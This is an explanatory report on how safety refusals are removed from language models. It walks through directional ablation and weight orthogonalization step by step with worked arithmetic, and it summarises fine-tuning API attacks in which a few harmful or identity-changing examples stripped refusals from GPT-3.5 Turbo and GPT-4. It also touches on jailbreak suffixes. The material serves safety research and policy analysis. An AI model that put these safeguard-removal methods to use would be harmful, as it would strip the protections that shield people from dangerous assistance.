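# Directional Ablation and Fine-Tuning APIs as Ways to Remove Safety Behaviour from Closed-Weight Models

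## Closed-weight models, their safeguards and the kinds of access outsiders get

A closed-weight model is an AI model whose developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that define it, on servers the developer controls, and sells or grants access through an interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o are examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines closed-weight models as those that outsiders can reach only through an API (application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's) or something similar. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, copy and alter them.

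Developers of both open-weight and closed-weight models train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and two techniques can undo that training. Directional ablation erases a single direction from a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing an input. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on new examples. Developers of closed-weight models do not give ordinary customers access to activations or weights, so people mostly use directional ablation on open-weight models. However, some of these developers have sold fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains its model on them and hosts the result, and the weights never leave the provider's servers.

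### A prompt on its way through a model

Most current language models are transformers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one example, an open-weight model with 116.8 billion weights (also called parameters). The weights take up 60.8 GiB, about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

Suppose a user types "Help me forge a prescription". A tokenizer splits the text into, say, five tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model looks up each token's vector of 2,880 numbers in a table. That vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

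There are 36 layers, and each makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "prescription" comes to reflect the word "forge" as well. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then works on each token's vector separately. In gpt-oss-120b this block consists of 128 alternative networks, and a router picks four of them for each token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions as follows, leaving out details such as normalisation. Here x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, and the attention term also draws on the vectors of the tokens before it:

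x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The vector x′ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into 201,088 scores, or logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again to get the next one.

All the vectors computed along the way are activations. The model adds a vector of 2,880 numbers twice in each of its 36 layers, which makes 207,360 numbers per token, or just over a million for the five tokens of the prompt. The activations differ with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations for any text, but recovering the weights from a record of the activations on a few prompts is much harder.

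### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Models learn to refuse requests through training, and no separate component handles refusal that someone could simply remove. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, it mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it on dialogue to follow some instructions and refuse others. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

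Each step of this training adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, and slightly less likely to begin with a helpful answer. By the end, the model responds to the forged-prescription prompt with "I'm sorry" where it might once have begun with "Sure". gpt-oss writes out some reasoning first, but the principle is the same. Refusals begin predictably enough that Arditi and colleagues could score them by searching replies for stock phrases like "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Before any tampering, the chat models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions.

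Safety behaviour of this sort is a trained-in safeguard, stored in the model's weights. Developers also try to keep models from learning hazardous information in the first place. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Removing refusals gives an attacker access to what the model learned in training, but the attacker has to supply anything it didn't learn.

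Providers also run safeguards outside the model's weights, including filters on prompts and outputs, usage logs and account bans. Many of the filters are classifiers, which are separate models that sort safe text from unsafe. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* quotes OpenAI describing safety classifiers as "a primary layer of defense" for its own and other large language models. Monitoring is another safeguard, and in November 2026 OpenAI said it now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

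A provider that hosts its own model has safeguards both trained into the model and built around it. If a request for a forged prescription gets past the model's trained refusal, an output filter may still block the response, and the provider may close the account of a customer who keeps trying. The provider can also add more external safeguards without retraining the model.

If someone else hosts the model, the provider's filters, logs and bans are absent. OpenAI tells developers who adopt gpt-oss that in some settings they will need extra safeguards of their own to replicate the protections built into its hosted products. The model's trained-in refusals come with its weights, but the new host can remove them by editing those weights. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine forms of tampering on 21 open-weight models and scored the results from 0 to 1 for how fully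 and convincingly the altered model complied with harmful requests. It counted only alterations that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth. For every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, at least one form of tampering pushed the compliance score above 0.74.

### Six levels of access

Hosting the model and holding the weights are the two ends of a range. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide it into black-box access (send inputs, observe outputs), grey-box access (some limited view of the internals) and white-box access (everything, including weights, activations and gradients, the quantities that training uses to work out how to adjust each weight). Removing refusals calls for a finer division, because seeing a model's internals and changing them are different powers.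 Roughly in order of how near they bring the holder to owning a copy, the levels are:

1. Text output: the holder sees the model's replies and can change only the prompt, and the provider can revoke access by closing the account or withdrawing the model.
2. Token probabilities: the holder also sees how probable the model made each candidate for the next token, still changes nothing inside the model, and depends on the provider to keep supplying the figures.
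3. Fine-tuning through an API: the holder sees no internals at all, but changes the weights indirectly by choosing the training examples, and loses the resulting model whenever the provider stops hosting it.
4. Reading activations: the holder sees the vectors inside the model for any prompt they run, changes none of them, and can lose this access at any time while the computation happens on the provider's servers.
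5. Changing activations: the holder can also overwrite those vectors partway through, which alters the answer and leaves the weights as they were, and the provider can revoke this on the same terms as reading.
6. Holding the weights: the holder can see and change everything, and the provider can revoke nothing.

A provider can revoke access to a closed-weight model very quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as it explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood the government to be worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts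 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The models came back with a new classifier meant to block exploit attempts, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. By contrast, OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that once it has released a model's weights, it cannot add mitigations or "revoke access".

A provider can also withdraw a customer's fine-tuned model, since the customer never receives a copy of it. Digital Matters' blog post *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed 17 OpenAI model identifiers due for shutdown that day, along with their fine-tuned versions. Those were routine retirements, but a provider could do the same to a model that a customer had tuned to stop refusing. The customer would keep the training examples and could try them on another model.

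That points to a general limit on revocation, which ends use of the model but leaves the holder with whatever they have already learned or saved. For example, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an outsider can use token probabilities to work out architectural details such as the width of the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b, that width is 2,880, and the last matrix turns those 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores. However many sets of scores an outsider collects, they vary in at most 2,880 independent ways, and with enough sets the outsider can count them. Access to activations and gradients could reveal more. Charnock and colleagues cite work suggesting that it might let someone recover internal parameters, in the extreme case the weights themselves, which that person could keep after the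 access was revoked. They think providers can reduce the risk by offering such access through an API that keeps the parameters on the providers' own servers.

Casper and colleagues call the most permissive arrangement of that kind "de facto white-box" access, in which the holder can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy them. In principle, then, a provider could let evaluators read and change activations and still be able to revoke their access. The discussion of research access covers whether providers should do this, and at what levels.

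### Why fine-tuning is hard to place

Experts disagree about which level of access includes fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reserve it for de facto white-box and white-box access. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on custom data one step lower, under grey-box, and keep only fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards) for white-box. Providers have sold a version of fine-tuning to customers who otherwise receive only text. Classifying it is difficult because a single scale has to rank both what people can see and what they can do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, proposes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. By that measure a fine-tuning API is weak access, because it brings the customer barely any closer to a copy,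 but it is a strong way to alter the model's behaviour because it changes the weights, which encode the refusals.

Developers can give evaluators a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the evaluator only exchanges text with the model. Someone who wants a model that does not refuse but lacks the developer's approval has to remove the refusals from the ordinary version.

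Directional ablation removes a model's refusals with fewer resources than any other known method. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found the direction that governs refusal by comparing activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Erasing it required no further training and no examples of harmful answers. However, the method requires access to the model's activations to find the direction, and the ability to change the activations or weights to erase it. A customer who buys text from a closed-weight provider has neither, so keeping the internals private blocks directional ablation, but this alone doesn't show that the refusals are safe from other methods.

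Customers have removed refusals from closed-weight models by uploading training examples to the provider's own paid fine-tuning API, without access to the model's weights or activations. Hossain and colleagues note that a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress a model's refusals, and that attackers can craft training data that gets past the provider's moderation. The fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can still filter its use or shut it off. Providers have no such control over a downloaded model that someone has ablated.

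## How directional ablation works and what access each step needs

A direction in activation space is an arrow of length one. In gpt-oss-120b the space has 2,880 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as in two dimensions. An activation x and a direction r are both lists of numbers. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives r·x, the component of x along r, which is how far x points in that direction.

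In the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, activations tend to have a larger component along the refusal direction when the request is harmful. Their method estimates candidate directions, tests them, and erases the best one. Later steps need more access to the model than earlier ones.

### Estimating the direction

The researchers ran each of their 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model. They recorded the residual stream at the few tokens that the chat software adds after the user's text to mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request but not yet written anything.

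At each layer, and at each of these token positions, they averaged the vectors from the harmful instructions, averaged the vectors from the harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = (mean of x over harmful instructions) − (mean of x over harmless instructions)

A single instruction's vector reflects its topic, length and wording, among other things. Most of these differences average out over many varied instructions, so the difference between the two sets' averages mainly reflects what consistently separates them. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the harmful instructions averaged (4, 5) while the harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

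This step requires reading activations for only a few hundred prompts. The researcher does the subtraction on their own computer. The recording stops before the reply begins, so the method needs no examples of harmful answers.

### Testing the candidates

The averaging produces one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five of these closing tokens, which gives 160 candidates, most of them poor. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They measured how likely the model was to refuse harmful instructions with the candidate erased, and whether adding the candidate made the model refuse harmless ones. They also measured how much erasing the candidate changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions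 match and larger when they differ.

They discarded candidates that failed to induce refusal when added, and those with a KL divergence of 0.1 or more. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because directions there are close to the output words and erasing one might only stop the model from writing the "I" of "I cannot". From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that reduced refusal the most. The chosen direction came from about a third of the way through Llama-3 70B's layers and more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B's, so the right layer in one model is a poor predictor of the right layer in another.

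"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" uses a score that avoids the slow process of generating a full reply for every test. It adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal in that model and converts the total, P, to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)).

Testing therefore requires more access than estimating, because the tester has to change activations partway through a run and see the resulting token probabilities. Someone who can only read activations can compute all 160 candidate directions for Llama-3 8B, but has no direct way to find out which one controls refusal.

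### Erasing it from the activations or from the weights

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along r:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the component of x along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The component of x′ along r is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and the part of x at right angles to r is unchanged.

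Subtracting the component along r once is not enough, because later attention and MLP blocks can write it back in. Arditi and colleagues removed it at every token, both at the start of each layer and between the layer's attention and MLP blocks. A 36-layer model therefore needs 72 subtractions per token. Whoever does this must be able to change activations on every request they don't want the model to refuse. If the provider revokes that access, they can keep r, which is only a few thousand numbers, but they can't use it on that model without another way to change its activations or weights.

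Weight orthogonalization makes the change permanent. It applies the same subtraction to each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, so that the matrix can no longer produce any output along r:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW contains the component of each column of W along r. For W = [[1, 2], [3, 1]], the columns (1, 3) and (2, 1) have components 3 and 2. Subtracting 3r from the first column and 2r from the second gives W′ = [[−0.8, 0.8], [0.6, −0.6]]. Both new columns have a component of zero along r, since 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

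The two methods give the same result, as the toy numbers show. Suppose the residual stream holds (0.8, −0.6), which is already free of r, and W receives the input (0, 1). The original matrix adds (2, 1), making (2.8, 0.4), and erasing the direction from that leaves (1.6, −1.2). The edited matrix adds (0.8, −0.6) instead, which gives (1.6, −1.2) directly. The results match only if the stream was free of r to begin with, so the edit has to cover every matrix that writes to it: the table of token vectors, the output matrix of each attention block and the output matrix of each MLP block, along with any constant terms they add.

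This version requires editing the weights, which in practice means having a copy of them. The edited model then runs without special software or further intervention. The change to each matrix is also low-rank, which matters when comparing ablation with fine-tuning.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Erasing the direction lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions across the 13 models, and Meta's Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text, rated many of the replies unsafe. Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, the experiments show that these models need the direction in order to refuse and that adding it is enough to cause a refusal.

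Arditi and colleagues then tested weight orthogonalization on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A classifier checked whether each reply carried out the request. Before the edit, the Llama-2 models complied at most 0.5% of the time and the Qwen models between 7% and 9.5%. After the edit, how often the models complied depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions that software places ahead of the conversation.

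| Edited model | Success rate with default system prompt | Success rate without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. This difference does not explain the whole gap, since giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its rate only to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for the edited Qwen 7B. An edited Llama-2 seems able to follow written instructions to refuse even after losing much of its trained-in refusal. This offers little protection against someone who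 holds the weights, since they can delete the system prompt. It could matter more when an outsider changes activations on a provider's server and the provider writes the prompt.

The edit did little damage to general ability. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), from 71.8 to 71.5 on ARC (school science) and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Most other models' scores changed by similarly small amounts, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. However, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a model without refusals may well answer them differently.

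The whole procedure cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Choosing the direction took about an hour for the largest models.

Another experiment suggests that text alone can sometimes suppress the same direction. The researchers added a jailbreak suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that makes a model comply, to harmful requests given to Qwen 1.8B. The component along r fell to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The jailbreak suffix shifted the attention of the relevant parts of the model from the request to itself. The researchers tested only one suffix on one small model, and such suffixes do not reliably transfer from open models to closed ones.

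Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also said that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that it is unclear what the vector represents, which might be something like harm or danger. Later work has examined both points.

### One direction or several

Averaging two sets of activations gives only one direction per layer and position, so it cannot show whether others exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and erasing it left answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. This search requires more access than averaging because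 it needs gradients as well as the ability to change activations.

They found many directions that work. Some of them form a cone, which is the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the b's are arrows at right angles to one another. Every arrow inside the cone controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because later layers mix them. They went on to find refusal directions that pass a stricter test, in which intervening on one leaves the other unaffected.

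Refusal therefore involves more than one direction, but erasing one can still weaken the others, because distinct directions can overlap. Suppose a second refusal direction in the toy example is (0.8, 0.6). Its component along r = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.96, so erasing r leaves (0.224, −0.168) and reduces its length from 1 to 0.28.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 types of refusal. Strengthening different directions mostly changed how the models phrased their refusals, while refusal rates stayed similar. Erasing a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 types suppressed refusal across categories. This suggests that how much the directions have in common matters more to an attacker than how many there are.

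The direction, as the difference between the two averages, may combine signals for harmfulness and refusal, because harmful instructions are also likely to be refused. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In their experiments, jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. If ablation has the same effect, an ablated model's activations would still represent a request as harmful, and a monitor with access to them could detect that.

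### Reasoning models

The chat models of 2024 had to refuse or comply from the first word of the reply. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and the outcome can change as they write it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) examined four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. The same prompt often led to refusal after one chain and compliance after another. With the chain fixed, the answers varied much less, and in gpt-oss-20b barely at all.

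That gives ablation a harder target. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated directions by comparing cases the model refused with cases it answered, which partly avoids confusing harmfulness with refusal. They recorded activations either just before the chain of thought or throughout it. Then they erased the direction and tested the four models on 24 prompts that all of them normally refused, scoring answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and convincing compliance).

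Compliance rose in every model, but unevenly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 0.89 when the direction came from its chain of thought, but only 0.29 when it came from the end of the prompt. gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.52 and 0.56, respectively. These averages count unfinished answers as zero, so some of the shortfall may reflect disrupted reasoning rather than refusal. The edited models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests, far more than the chat models of 2024 did.

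Chain of thought itself may make ablating a single direction less effective, even without deliberative alignment, the training in which gpt-oss learned to reason about safety rules. Qwen3-8B learned its reasoning by imitating a larger model, with no reinforcement learning of its own, and scored 0.50, about the same as gpt-oss-20b at 0.60. This evidence comes from only four fairly small models, so the explanation remains uncertain.

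### A 320-billion-parameter model

The largest model in this later work is GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters. Like gpt-oss-120b, it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 288 alternative networks, called experts, and use eight of them for each token. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, removed one direction from its weights, and refusal rates on seven sets of harmful prompts fell by 41 to 89 percentage points. The rate fell from 97% to 8% on one set, but only from 100% to 48% on another.

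GLM-5.3-Flash also differs from older models in having four parallel residual streams, which the layers mix by multiplying each whole vector by a number and adding the results. This mixing doesn't protect the model from ablation, because adding vectors that have no component along r can never create one.

The experts mattered more. Shi and colleagues tested a model on 256 harmful prompts, of which it refused 94.9%, then erased the direction from the outputs of different parts of the network. Erasing it from only the attention blocks lowered the refusal rate by 3.9 points, from only the dense and shared MLP blocks by 1.6, and from only the experts by 14.8. Erasing it from all three lowered the rate by 77.6 points, nearly four times the sum of the separate effects. An edit that misses some matrices that write to the residual stream can therefore leave most refusals intact, and a researcher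 who tried such an edit could wrongly conclude that the model resists ablation.

Some refusals survived the complete edit. On one prompt set, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods. On another, it refused none of 31 cybercrime requests. The researchers then fitted new directions to the three categories with the highest refusal rates and erased up to 12 at once, but 20% to 47% of the refusals remained. They could not identify what produces these remaining refusals. This pattern is unfortunate for anyone worried about cyberattacks, because refusals of cybercrime requests were the easiest to remove.

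The edit had no detectable effect on four tests of general ability, although the data don't rule out a drop of up to 3.7 points on MMLU. This seems better for an attacker than the losses in smaller reasoning models, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because three of the four tests were multiple-choice questions that Shi and colleagues scored from the probability of the answer letter, without long reasoning. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since OrcaRouter, the programme behind the paper, had already published the edited model. They report that the edit requires eight H100 graphics processors and about five minutes of writing to disk.

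### Newer models are not uniformly harder to ablate

Hobbyists who publish edited models call this kind of weight edit "abliteration", and some of them say it works less well on recent releases. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's answers to harmless prompts. A separate classifier then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

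The difference between older and newer releases varied by model family. After one variant of directional ablation, OLMo-2-32B still refused 3.6% of the prompts, while its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, refused 65.0%. With the same variant, the older Mistral Small release refused 6.9% and the newer one 4.0%. Averaged over the direction-based variants, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older release's to 37 points above it. Young also tried a method that optimises each matrix separately instead of using a direction. It cut refusals to 0.6% in the newer Gemma model but only to 40.4% in the newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

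Some of the apparent resistance comes from the fixed budget, so a model that resists one standard attempt may not resist someone with more time. Young ran the same test on edited versions of several of these models that other people had already published. A public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the prompts, against 10.8% for the best of Young's own edits, and a public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, against 14.0%. Neither public version had lost more than about a point of general ability.

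All of these experiments used open-weight models, so they do not directly test the warning about proprietary ones. They do weaken the idea that size alone would protect a closed-weight model. Results differed between model families of similar size, which suggests that training matters more than size, and outsiders seldom know in detail how a closed model was trained. Someone who gained access to a closed model's internals could reasonably expect ablation to remove many of its refusals, but would have to try it to find out how many.

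### What different variants cost the model

The small losses reported in 2024 came from one careful version of the method. Young's 2025 comparison covered four public implementations on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, about a quarter of that model's original score. Of the two, only the gain is close to the measurement error. Two simple, single-pass implementations lost less than a third of a point on average across three models, while one that automatically searches for the best settings gave much less consistent results. Scores on word problems may fall most because the problems take several steps, and a small error in an early step can spoil the final answer.

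Choosing a better direction can reduce the damage from ablation. Ablating the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. Across the seven models they tested, their method reduced the drop by 40% on average. So part of the drop occurred because ablating the averaged direction removed more than refusal.

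Removing more of a model's refusals can reduce its abilities. In Young's 2026 experiments on Gemma-4-31B, a correction that made the edit more complete lowered refusal by another 19.9 points, but it also lowered the model's average score on five ability tests by 21.4 points. The usual safeguard is to check that the probabilities for the first token of each harmless reply barely change, but this did not reliably prevent large losses in ability.

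Ablation does not make a model more capable, even when it leaves existing abilities intact. In an experiment Young cites, ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

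## How fine-tuning through an API removes refusals

Customers of a fine-tuning API cannot ablate the model, but in 2023 fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of one hosted model's refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also unintentionally weakened refusals.

### From training file to hosted model

The customer first writes a text file of example conversations. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, each line holds one conversation, which ends with the reply the customer wants from the model and can include a system prompt. The file needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer then uploads the file, picks a model to train and starts the job.

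Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe the provider's training as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired reply in example i. The loss L is small when the model gives the desired replies a high probability. The provider's software runs a batch of examples through the model, computes the gradient and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce L. An epoch is one pass through the whole file. The sample job in OpenAI's guide ran for 10 epochs with one example per batch and finished in about 15 minutes.

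The customer gets back a name for the new model, beginning with "ft:", and uses it in requests like any other model name. OpenAI also saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each of the last three epochs and reports metrics such as loss for each one. The customer can send prompts to a checkpoint but cannot download it. The original weights, the change Δθ, and the activations and gradients from training stay with the provider. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments, the number of epochs was the only training setting a customer could control.

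### Why a few examples can be enough

The loss on a reply is the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities, so the least likely tokens contribute the most. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 as the first token of its reply to "Help me forge a prescription". If the desired reply begins with "Sure", that token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. The rest of the reply is easier to predict after that, and a later token with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. Gradient descent raises each desired token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.99 for "Sure" and 0.1 for the later token. Training on compliant replies therefore has its largest effect on how replies begin.

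Safety training also mostly affects the beginnings of replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful requests, and found that the two differed mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens. A pretrained Llama-2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

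They then fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of test instructions before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its probabilities shifted most at the first few tokens, as expected from the arithmetic above.

This also helps explain why the effect spreads to unrelated requests, since refusals begin in much the same way whatever the topic. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B started 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Training that makes these openings less likely after one kind of harmful request tends to make them less likely after others, and the model can then use what it learned in pretraining to write the rest of the answer. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by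 the researchers who ran the 2023 experiments, supports this reading. Their fine-tuned models answered requests for malware and bomb-making instructions though the training examples covered neither, which suggested that fine-tuning had removed safety behaviour broadly without teaching new skills.

The evidence comes from chat models that refuse in their first few words, so it may apply less well to reasoning models. Other explanations could also be true at the same time. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a paper on how individual examples degrade safety, lists several. One is that safety training changes only a sparse set of weights, and another is that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned from its much larger pretraining data.

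### The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

In August 2023, OpenAI launched a new fine-tuning API that covered GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. By October, Qi and colleagues had used it to remove most of the model's refusals. They ran the same tests on the open-weight Llama-2 7B chat model for comparison.

Their benchmark had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

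| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 7B before | Llama-2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples, 10 epochs | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

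Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20. This was nearly as effective at removing refusals as using 100 examples, which produced a harmful response rate only three percentage points higher.

The identity-changing examples contained no harmful requests or answers. They trained the model to take on the identity of a different assistant, one that always obeys. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose with repeated training, from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. The researchers also described the new identity in the system prompt during testing, but without fine-tuning, that prompt did not get past the model's safeguards.

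These figures depend on GPT-4's judgement of what counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues did not assess how realistic or serious the resulting harms would be. They found that the fine-tuned models kept their general abilities.

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether refusals were harder to remove from GPT-4, a more capable model. They fine-tuned it on 340 examples while working with OpenAI as part of a red-teaming effort (an authorised attempt to find weaknesses). An open-weight Llama-2 70B model without refusals wrote the answers in those examples. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 4 of 59 test prompts (6.8%) before training and on 56 (94.9%) afterwards. A person judged the replies this time, and counted partial answers as harmful.

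Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245. Preparing the data cost about $180, and training cost $63.18. The training figure is an estimate because OpenAI had not published a price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

GPT-4 kept most of its abilities after fine-tuning. Its MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its largest drop on the five benchmarks was 3 points, on a test of common-sense reasoning. A weaker model wrote the example answers, so fine-tuning probably stopped GPT-4 from refusing to share harmful knowledge it already had, rather than teaching it that knowledge.

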